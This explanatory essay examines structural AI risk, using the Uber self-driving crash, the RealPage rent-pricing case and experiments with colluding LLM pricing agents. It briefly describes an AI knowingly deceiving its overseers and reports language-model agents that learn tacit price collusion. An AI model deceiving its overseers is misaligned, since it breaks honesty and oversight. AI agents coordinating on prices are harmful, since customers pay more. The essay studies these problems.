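# Structural risks from advanced AI and why each may need its own remedy

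## What counts as a structural risk

A structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk of harm that comes from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. The harm can occur even if nobody is malicious and no AI system malfunctions. Researchers usually compare it to climate change, to which every driver and power station adds a little and which none of them could stop by giving up fossil fuels on their own. The term entered AI policy in 2019 in a criticism of how analysts were classifying AI's dangers, and researchers still disagree about whether it names a kind of risk at all.

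The most explicit definition comes from Google DeepMind, which trains some of the most capable AI models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes an approach to preventing "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, and divides the risks into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends and gets an AI system to bring about, as when a hacker has a model help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, for instance by giving its overseers a persuasive answer that it knows to be wrong. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it, as when an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction) runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural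 risks are harms that arise from interactions among several parties, whether people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system's alignment or safety controls.

Shah and colleagues group dangers by what one would do about them. A developer can restrict access and monitor requests to guard against a hostile user, improve training and oversight to guard against a hostile AI, and rely mostly on ordinary safety engineering where there is no adversary. For structural risks, they list the driver as "Incentives, culture, etc." and offer no matching set of tools. They also warn that the four areas overlap and leave gaps, so a real incident may belong to several of them or to none.

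They then leave structural risks out of scope because the category is much bigger than the others, each risk in it often needs "a bespoke approach", and an AI developer is badly placed to supply the remedy, which tends to be a new norm or institution. These reasons have little to do with how likely or serious the risks are, whereas mistakes are out of scope because existing safety practice already makes severe harm from them unlikely. Later they add that people may have to settle politically what counts as a solution to a structural risk. They see some use for their own work here, because if developers can train models to follow any target they choose, governments can hold models to fuzzy standards that no one could otherwise enforce.

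In June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for technical research on large numbers of interacting agents, which is part of the neglected area (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The text of the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes work on the safety and alignment of individual models as insufficient by itself. The call marks a change of emphasis, but it funds research and does not create an institution.

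### Where the idea came from

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, had helped to introduce the idea six years earlier. At the time, most writers divided AI risk into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody wanted. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories describe only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policymakers then concentrate on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to a well-known and still contested account of the First World War. On this account, European railways ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all, which pushed governments with largely defensive aims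 towards war.

Social scientists distinguish agency, which is what particular people choose to do, from structure, which is the incentives, rules and circumstances in which they choose. Analysts who think in terms of accidents or misuse look for an agent whose behaviour led to the harm, such as a careless engineer or a criminal who had access to the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare such situations to an avalanche. One can ask which skier set it off, but if the slope is steep enough some skier will, so it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

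AI can alter the structure within which people act, including people who never use an AI system. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden missiles, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow in which no AI took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention markets that tip towards monopoly because AI favours large firms. Existing structures also shape how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carry serious accident risks, but still expected the United States to turn to them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

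### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure acting on AI was a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Drawing on later reporting, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the woman in time, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Early commentators had blamed the car's vision software.

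Nine months after that essay appeared, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation and found that several failures had contributed to the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes its findings. Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so the commentators who blamed its vision were partly right. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The company said this was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as reported in Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). That left the person in the driver's seat as the last safeguard, and she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as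 the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

The fatal Uber crash, the founding example of a structural AI risk, does not count as one under DeepMind's 2025 definition, because a change in one person's behaviour or in one system's safety controls would very likely have saved the woman's life. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least soften the impact. Volvo simulated the encounter with its own safety system working and avoided the crash in 17 of 20 runs, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

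Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche example already contains their answer. They care less about this crash than about crashes of this sort. Even if the operator had looked up that night, Uber would have sent out the same cars the next night, with the same braking system disabled and another operator lulled by hours of uneventful driving. The same counterfactual question can therefore have different answers for a single event and for a pattern of events.

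Even when viewed as part of a wider pattern, Uber's fatal test-car crash is a mixed case, because one company could do a good deal alone. Uber made Volvo's automatic braking available again, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk. But Uber acted only after a death and a federal inquiry, and the NTSB also sought changes beyond the company. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety assessment from everyone who tests such cars on public roads, and it asked Arizona to vet each developer's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before granting a permit. These are structural remedies because they would change the rules for other developers as well as Uber.

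### Two tests that can disagree

Shah and colleagues define structural risks in two ways. In their extended abstract, they use a counterfactual test of whether the harm would still have happened if one actor or one system had behaved differently. Later, in the passage on structural risks, they describe harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause stretches over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". This second definition depends on intent and speed rather than on the number of actors.

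The two tests give different results for a fast market crash. Suppose that hundreds of trading programs each sell when prices fall, and that every sale pushes prices down further, a pattern often associated with the American market crash of May 2010. If any one program were removed, the others would still sell, so the crash passes the counterfactual test. But it is over within minutes, so it fails the slow-cause test. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from structural risks partly by how short the sequence of outputs is, which would favour classifying the crash as a mistake. Yet the remedies they list for mistakes include more capable systems, automatic checks on each system's actions and careful deployment in stages. It is hard to see how more capable programs would help if every program already did exactly what its owner wanted.

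Trading firms spent years automating before the market crash, so a defender could reply that the crash was fast but its cause was slow. The two tests would then give the same result. But nearly every harm, including the Tempe crash, has some slow cause in its background, so requiring one does not separate structural risks from other risks.

The tests can also give conflicting results in the opposite direction. In one of the paper's examples, everybody relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, and society's values gradually stop changing. Nobody intends this and it takes years, but if a single company trains the assistant, that company might be able to prevent the outcome by training it differently. Another example is AI that makes deniable attacks easier, where the attacker does intend harm.

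The counterfactual test is the more useful of the two because it helps regulators decide what to do. If better conduct by one party would have prevented the harm, regulators can start by demanding it. Otherwise, they have to change something that several parties face at once.

The test has to cover only the parties whose conduct produces the harm, not those who might have regulated them, because almost any harm could have been avoided if one sufficiently powerful actor, such as a national legislature, had behaved differently. Companies are hard to classify because the definition mentions one person and one system but not one organisation, and a company may be a single actor or a few thousand people with conflicting incentives. The test is also not enough on its own. If two hackers independently disable the same hospital, stopping either of them would not have prevented the harm, but these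 are two cases of misuse, not a structural risk. The definition excludes them because it also requires the harm to arise from dynamics among the parties.

### A kind of risk, or a way of looking at risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that a structural *perspective* should complement the accident and misuse perspectives. Within four years, structural risk had become a third category. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, gives accident, misuse and structural risks as the most general typology of catastrophic risks from AI.

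Clarke and Whittlestone argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) that if structure is a lens, it can be applied to any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much good it would do to change them. Their examples overlap with older categories such as misuse. In one, researchers respond to an incentive when they publish a language model to advance their careers, and other people then misuse the model to flood the internet with lies. The post keeps two loose groups, "AI risks with structural causes" and "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", which match the two directions of influence described in 2019. Clarke later became more sceptical. He wrote in the comments that harm comes from bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often from all three, and that sorting cases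 by which one "mostly" applies seemed unnecessary to him.

AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk of human extinction or something comparably final) is structural, as climate change is. He thinks "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, which excuses developers, while "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, the realistic danger lies between the two, in ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a small increase in everyone's risk in return for a large benefit to themselves.

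Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, replied to Krueger's post that he thought "accident" carried more blame than "structural". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounded to him as if no one in particular had done wrong. Krueger agreed about the tone but maintained that without the structural framing, people conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and miss the incentives that reward carelessness. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended a distinction between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does not, but he also gave the best counterexample to the division of risks into accident and misuse. In his example, two countries at war each deploy an AI that fights as instructed, and humanity dies in the crossfire. This fits neither category, because both systems followed their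 instructions and neither government intended human extinction.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats structural risk as a distinct class, yet also says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He divides the class by whether a social force or the technology comes first. A race that pushes a company to release a model before testing it properly is a social force, while the algorithms that select what people see on social media are an example of the technology coming first. He adds a third group to Clarke's two for feedback loops, in which social forces and technology make each other worse. Kilian admits that deciding what came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". A larger difficulty is that his class is very broad. It includes the use of an AI system to design a bioweapon as a case where the technology comes first, though most people would call that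 misuse.

Experts also disagree about how to classify risks from interacting AI agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats "single agent or several" as one of several properties that any risk can have, such as whether its source is human or machine. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent calls multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another suspects that they could be a key way people lose track of what millions of agents are doing.

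Much of this dispute eases once the purpose of the label is clear. Anyone explaining why a harm happened should always look at incentives, so Clarke and Whittlestone are right that the lens excludes nothing when used for that purpose. But deciding who must act requires a boundary, and the counterfactual test draws a usable one around a particular harm. A race between developers may pass the test, for example, while one reckless release within that race fails it. The test does not produce a fixed list of structural risks or support claims that some percentage of all AI risk is structural.

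### What officials mean by systemic risk

Laws and official reports mostly use a related term, systemic risk, which they give several meanings. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term from its origins in finance, through the study of bank runs, to a standard definition, the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than just one of its parts. For example, one bank fails, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and the losses spread. Systemic and structural risk overlap, but they are not the same. A structural harm may involve no collapse, and a cascade that would never have begun without one bank's recklessness is not a structural risk, because it fails the counterfactual test.

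The European Union's AI Act moves further from the idea of structural risk. Under its *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the most advanced models. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The law's accompanying code of practice specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Most of that is misuse or misalignment in DeepMind's scheme, and a company could work through all four risks without examining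 how its model interacts with anyone else's.

Hacker and colleagues think the drafters of the AI Act made a conceptual error by tying systemic risk to the power of a single model, when decades of work on finance had tied it to the connections between institutions. A modest model built into many hospitals or banks may matter more than a powerful one that few people use. Under the Act's definition, a model can also stop counting as systemically risky when newer models overtake it, even if people go on using it exactly as before. Hacker and colleagues prefer the reach-based approach of the EU's earlier Digital Services Act, which imposes duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

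The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and notes that the AI Act uses the term differently. It groups these risks into effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy. This definition is closer to structural risk, but it emphasises how widely people use AI rather than how users and systems affect one another. It covers the weakening of a person's critical thinking through reliance on a chatbot, for example, even if no one else uses the chatbot in the same way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies the term to groups of AI systems that communicate, with dangers such as undesirable coalitions. Readers who see "systemic risk" in an official document should therefore check how that document defines it.

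### Why one careful firm may not be enough

Two concepts from economics explain much about harms that pass the counterfactual test. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in choosing it, such as the effect of exhaust fumes on pedestrians. An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour alone, and it can be bad for everyone in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which a simplified, invented version of Uber's choice can illustrate.

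Firms A and B run self-driving taxis in the same city. Together they sell 100 million rides a year, at a profit of $1 a ride. Each firm decides whether to keep a sensitive emergency brake switched on. The brake saves lives but makes the ride jerky, which passengers dislike. If both firms make the same choice, they split the rides equally. If only one firm switches the brake off, it gets 80 million rides and its rival gets 20 million. Each ride without the brake also costs the industry an average of 50 cents, split equally between the firms, because crashes frighten the public away from both. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

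| | B keeps the brake on | B switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the brake on** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 0, B earns 60 |
| **A switches it off** | A earns 60, B earns 0 | A earns 25, B earns 25 |

In the entry where only A switches off, A sells 80 million rides and bears a cost of 25 cents on each, so it keeps 80 − 20 = 60. B sells 20 million rides and bears the same total cost of 20, so it keeps nothing.

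If B keeps its brake on, A earns 50 by keeping its own on and 60 by switching it off. If B switches its brake off, A earns 0 with its own on and 25 with it off. A therefore earns more by switching off whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both switch off and earn 25 each, though both could have earned 50. This is an equilibrium because either firm would drop from 25 to 0 if it alone turned its brake back on. The cause is an externality. If both brakes are on and A switches its own off, A gains 10 but B loses 50. The table also leaves out the pedestrians, who bear the worst of the harm.

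Suppose that A's managers decide to do the right thing anyway. A loses its profit and most of its passengers move to B, so the number of rides without a working brake falls only from 100 million to 80 million. Under the counterfactual test, changing one actor leaves four-fifths of the harm in place. The decision may well also put A out of business, after which B can take A's remaining rides.

A regulator can change these payoffs by fining firms that switch off the brake. With a $30 million fine, switching it off would earn A $30 million instead of $50 million if B is careful, and lose A $5 million instead of breaking even if B is careless, so A leaves the brake on either way. A $15 million fine would keep two careful firms careful, because a firm that switched off its brake would earn $45 million instead of $50 million. But it would not change the behavior of two careless firms, because a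 firm that reformed alone would still fall from $10 million to nothing. The same fine can therefore work in one city and fail in another, depending on how the firms were behaving when it was introduced. Between countries there may be nobody to levy the fine, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected structural risks to be hardest to manage there. They say a substitute would require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, a technical means of monitoring them, and a credible way to punish whoever crosses them.

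Repetition can sometimes make a regulator unnecessary. If the two firms face the same choice every year, A can keep its brake on as long as B does and switch it off permanently if B ever switches off its own. B would then gain an extra $10 million this year by cheating but lose $25 million in every later year, so a patient firm will keep its brake on. Pedestrians benefit from the firms' restraint in this example, but when sellers avoid undercutting each other, their customers pay higher prices.

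## Rent-setting software and pricing agents that keep prices high

Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices high by not undercutting one another, whether or not they ever agree to do so. Pricing software can produce collusion in two ways. Competing landlords can give their private data to one company, whose program recommends a rent to each of them. Or each seller can run its own pricing program, with no shared supplier and no contact between the firms, and the programs can settle on high prices by reacting to each other. American prosecutors have spent years on a case of the first kind. Separate programs are the clearer example of a structural risk, though the evidence on them comes mostly from laboratory experiments.

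### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024), estimated that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings used a RealPage algorithm. The federal government sued the company in August 2024 and added six large property managers to the suit in January 2025. Its fullest explanation of the case is the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which accompanied a proposed settlement. The account below is the government's version, which RealPage has not admitted and which never went to trial.

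Two of RealPage's three products used data that landlords do not publish, such as rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage took this data from the software landlords use to collect rent and track leases. In training, it fitted statistical models to data from many landlords. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted how likely a current tenant was to renew. At runtime, the program applied the models to a particular building and recommended a rent for each floor plan, based partly on unpublished data from nearby competitors.

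Not knowing how full other buildings are pushes landlords to compete. A landlord with empty apartments who can't tell whether the building across the street is full has reason to cut the rent, because tenants might otherwise go there. If a program has data showing that the other building is nearly full, it can recommend not cutting the rent. The Department of Justice makes the same point in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, one of the property managers it sued, where it argues that landlords who cannot see each other's private data are more likely to act independently and offer tenants better terms.

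Prosecutors also objected to rules in the software that RealPage called guardrails. The program calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents. It would recommend a rent above the ceiling but never one below the floor. Landlords could reject a recommendation, although the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours strong enforcement, notes that RealPage allegedly made rejection slow and awkward and encouraged clients to accept automatically. According to the complaint, both RealPage and its clients said that a rising tide lifts all ships. RealPage also hosted meetings where rival landlords discussed pricing strategy.

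The government argued that this broke the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition, in two ways. It said landlords had agreed to pool sensitive information through RealPage, and had separately agreed to use a program that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that competitors without similar private data could not keep up.

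### How much rents rose

One landlord told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, according to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led to the first lawsuits. By itself, this is weak evidence that the software raised rents, since rents may have been rising for everybody. RealPage's lawyer says the company's use of data has led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments.

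*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) suggests that both sides have a point. Calder-Wang and Kim identified by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software, and matched this to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Good software would raise rents in a boom for the innocent reason that it detects the boom sooner, so they also looked at the recession. Between 2008 and 2010, landlords with the software charged less than comparable landlords without it and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer. The software did make rents respond faster to the market, in both directions.

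Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods where the software was more and less common. If it only helps landlords set rents faster, rents and occupancy among its users should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. If it makes landlords price jointly, its users should charge more and accept more empty apartments where it is common, because tenants there have fewer alternatives. The data showed the second pattern among users of the same program, and no significant effect from buildings that used a different one.

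Higher costs in some neighbourhoods could also produce that pattern. The economists therefore modelled how renters in ten cities choose between apartments, and tested whether landlords using the same program were maximising their joint profit or each maximising its own. Joint profit fitted the data better, both for users of RealPage's YieldStar and for users of Lease Rent Options, a competing product that RealPage bought in December 2017. It did not fit better when users of the two products were treated as one group, and the test on the merged company was inconclusive.

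Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the effect of coordination at $25 a month per apartment in 2019, across about 4.2 million apartments. That comes to roughly $1.3 billion a year, though their paper gives $1.5 billion. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days after the date on the paper, they put the monthly figure at $53. The White House economists had estimated $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion for 2023, as the housing coalition NLIHC reported in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since the highest monthly figure is almost three times the lowest.

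None of these numbers proves a conspiracy. Calder-Wang and Kim describe their result as "not forensic evidence of collusion", and they never saw the algorithm, so they can't say how joint pricing came about. A related draft, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues' *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), starts from the point that, in theory, pooling information can change prices even when everyone keeps competing. An enforcer who treats all pooling as price-fixing may therefore count some harmless effects as collusion.

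### What the settlement changed

Under the settlement, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. The Department of Justice allowed a few exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage may use figures from a building in another metropolitan area. Nonpublic data used for training must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. RealPage's existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models may not use nonpublic data to distinguish between any areas within the country. Because renters look for homes within a city, these geographic limits are meant to keep the models from learning the conditions in any one local market.

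The guardrails must become symmetrical, so if the program can go 5% above its ceiling, it must also be able to go 5% below its floor. Each landlord sets its own percentage. RealPage may not reward clients for accepting recommendations, phone rival landlords for their figures or host discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check on the company for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months, and government staff may inspect the code. The arrangement lasts seven years, or as little as four if the government decides it is no longer needed. RealPage paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

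A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). It settles only the federal government's claims. North Carolina told WSOC-TV, a local broadcaster, that its own case against RealPage was still active. A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves them nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A separate class action that renters brought in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million. A court approved them, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 that Strupp reported on in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). For scale, $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments adds up to $360 million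 in about three and a half months.

The American Antitrust Institute thinks the federal settlement may fail even if RealPage obeys it. In its analysis, a cartel manager collects the members' information and gives them a common rule for setting prices. The settlement mostly restricts the information. Suppose RealPage told every client in a city to raise rents by 20%. Each landlord would know that its rivals had probably received similar advice, so each could safely raise rents by 10% without anyone needing private data.

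The Institute also found gaps in the limits on data. Landlords can still enter what they have learned about their rivals, and the Institute reads the settlement as letting the program use those entries. RealPage can also train its models on recent local data that is public, including government statistics and monthly figures from the property website Zillow. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, another campaign group, was blunter in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025): "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" According to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026), the government told the court that the settlement fully resolves its concerns.

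The example of the 20% rise is a guess about how landlords would behave, and it is less convincing now that each landlord sets its own limits and RealPage may not press anyone to accept its recommendations. The complaint about public data is stronger. The government has since asked more of a landlord, Pinnacle, than it asked of RealPage. The settlement that the Department of Justice proposed in September 2026 would bar Pinnacle from using any outside program trained on other landlords' data, however old. If RealPage had to follow the same rule for all its clients, it could no longer pool their data at all. It is too early to tell whether RealPage's milder settlement lowers rents, because the court approved it less than seven months ago and most leases run for a year.

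### One company at the centre

By the counterfactual test, the RealPage case does not meet the strict definition of a structural risk, because one company could have prevented most of the alleged harm. RealPage could have done so by no longer using competing landlords' private data and by removing its lopsided guardrails. A single landlord who dropped the software would have prevented very little, since the others would have gone on pooling their data.

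As with Uber's test cars, the answer is less clear for the wider pattern. Until 2017, Lease Rent Options had a market share comparable to YieldStar's, and Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among its users too. If RealPage had never existed, landlords might well have pooled their pricing through somebody else, since they profit from doing so. Still, the government could sue one company, put a monitor inside it and change the software for millions of apartments at once, which it can't do when the pricing programs are separate and no single company controls them.

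### How separate programs can keep prices high

Two pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating if they compete repeatedly and each can punish the other for a price cut. The taxi firms in the earlier example stayed careful for the same reason. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this using a simple model of two sellers, in which each seller's sales fall when it raises its price and rise when its rival does.

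In an invented example with two sellers, each seller's sales in a round are 40, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Each unit costs $10 to make.

- If each seller does the best it can for itself, both charge $20. Each sells 20 units and earns $200. This is the competitive price.
- If both charge $25, each sells only 15 units but earns $225.
- If one charges $20 while the other stays at $25, the cheaper seller sells 25 units and earns $250. The dearer one sells 10 and earns $150.

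In a single round, a seller who undercuts a rival charging $25 earns an extra $25, so the high price would not last. Suppose instead that the rounds continue indefinitely and each seller charges $25 as long as both did so in the previous round, and otherwise charges $20 forever. A seller who undercuts then gains $25 once and earns $25 less in every later round. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value a seller places today on a dollar earned in the next round. Keeping the price high is worth 225/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 250 + 200δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is worth at least as much whenever δ is at least 1/2, so two sellers who value the next round at least half as much as the current one can both stay at $25, while their customers pay a quarter more and buy a quarter less.

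The threat works only if the rival notices the price cut. Suppose it detects a cut with probability ρ in each round and otherwise carries on as before. The same comparison then gives a threshold of δ = 1/(1 + ρ). If every cut is visible, the threshold is still 1/2. If the rival notices only half the time, it rises to 2/3, and if the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough. Being able to see a competitor's prices can therefore help keep prices high, even though it sounds like something that would make a market competitive.

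Real programs do not solve these equations, and for a long time it was unclear whether they would find such a strategy unaided. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) tested this with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps track of how profitable each one is in each situation. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The punishment was temporary rather than permanent, but it worked in the same way.

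There were good reasons to doubt that this would happen outside a simulation. Keppo and colleagues note that in later studies, small details such as how a program explores new prices changed the result, and that such methods are difficult to scale up to real markets. Language models partly solve the scaling problem, because they can adapt to a new market without retraining and their training data already includes textbooks on competition. Fish and colleagues (2025) found that agents built on language models also collude. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, these agents may reach collusion faster than Q-learning programs, and rewording their instructions changes how high prices go but does not bring them down to the competitive level.

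### What breaks the pattern in experiments

Those experiments mostly put near-identical programs against each other. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the sellers differ, as real firms do. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download. In each round, an agent chose a price and then saw its own sales and profit, but it never learned the formula behind them. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by instructing them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. They also varied how much of its rival's price history each agent could see.

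| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data and one with less | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
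| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Bichler and colleagues (October 2026) found that two patient pricing agents pushed prices up by about a fifth. In their written reasoning, the agents focused on avoiding a destructive price war. Limiting one agent's view of its rival's prices removed about two-thirds of the rise, as the theory predicts. The outcome also depended on which price history the agents saw and how the researchers deployed them.

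Adding sellers eventually reduced collusion, but not steadily. Three agents took longer than two to reach a stable high price, but that price was higher. With four, the price was lower and less stable, and with five, no lasting collusion appeared before the experiment ended. A difference in size between the models barely affected the price. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, which made it easy for them to coordinate.

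The percentages would be different in a real market, since this one is simplified. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a commercial model, GPT-5-mini, and found the same main patterns. They also note that Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, though this practice is too new for there to be much public data. The best field evidence concerns older software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing algorithms. There was no such increase at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software was weakening competition and not simply pricing better.

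### Applying the test to independent agents

The petrol stations seem to fail the counterfactual test, because if margins rise only when both adopt the software, either could have prevented the harm by staying out. In the experiments, replacing one of two patient agents with a short-sighted one cut the price rise from 22% to 10%, so changing one agent reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. We should expect some effect in a market of two, because each participant is half the market.

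This is the clearer structural case because nobody has done anything that a regulator could tell them to stop. RealPage could stop using its clients' private data, but a petrol station that watches a rival's prices and declines to start a price war is behaving as any sensible owner would, and its software is doing what the owner asked. Better alignment would not help either, since an agent that more faithfully followed the instruction to maximise long-run profit would, if anything, collude more reliably. Neither seller has a reason to change alone. In the invented example, a seller who goes back to $20 earns $250 once and $200 from then on, instead of $225 every time.

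### Which remedies reach independent agents

American competition law mostly prohibits agreements between rivals, so a firm may charge a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same, as long as they have not agreed to do so. This rule works reasonably well for human sellers, who usually have to talk to collude and so leave evidence, but programs that need only each other's prices to coordinate leave very little evidence.

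New state laws go further than the RealPage settlement but don't close this gap. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be private, which addresses Hepner's complaint. But a firm breaks the law only if it uses or distributes the algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if it coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines prices, supply or lease dates from several owners. It also applies to the companies that run the software. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have moved to ban similar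 tools, according to ProPublica.

Two shops that each run their own pricing agent fall outside New York's law because they do not rent out homes. California's law might apply if both shops happen to use the same language model and feed it each other's prices. A prosecutor could argue that the model is a common pricing algorithm, but would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. The shops could also avoid that argument by using different models, since pricing agents can keep prices high without sharing one.

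Restricting data looks more promising, and Keppo and colleagues present their result on price data as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. But that case concerns private lease terms, while their agents could no longer see a rival's past prices, which most shops and airlines display so that customers can compare them. Hiding those prices from competitors would generally mean hiding them from customers too, and a customer who can't compare prices is easy to overcharge. Renters lose nothing when landlords stop exchanging private lease terms, so restricting data suits rents much better than groceries.

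Another remedy is to change the agents. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such an instruction would cost a firm almost nothing to write, but the firm would lose its share of the higher profits, $25 a round in the invented example, so few firms will volunteer. A regulator could require the instruction, but would need a way to check what firms tell their agents and whether prices fall. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that tests like theirs could help authorities decide which markets to investigate, especially if the authorities can also demand to see the algorithm.

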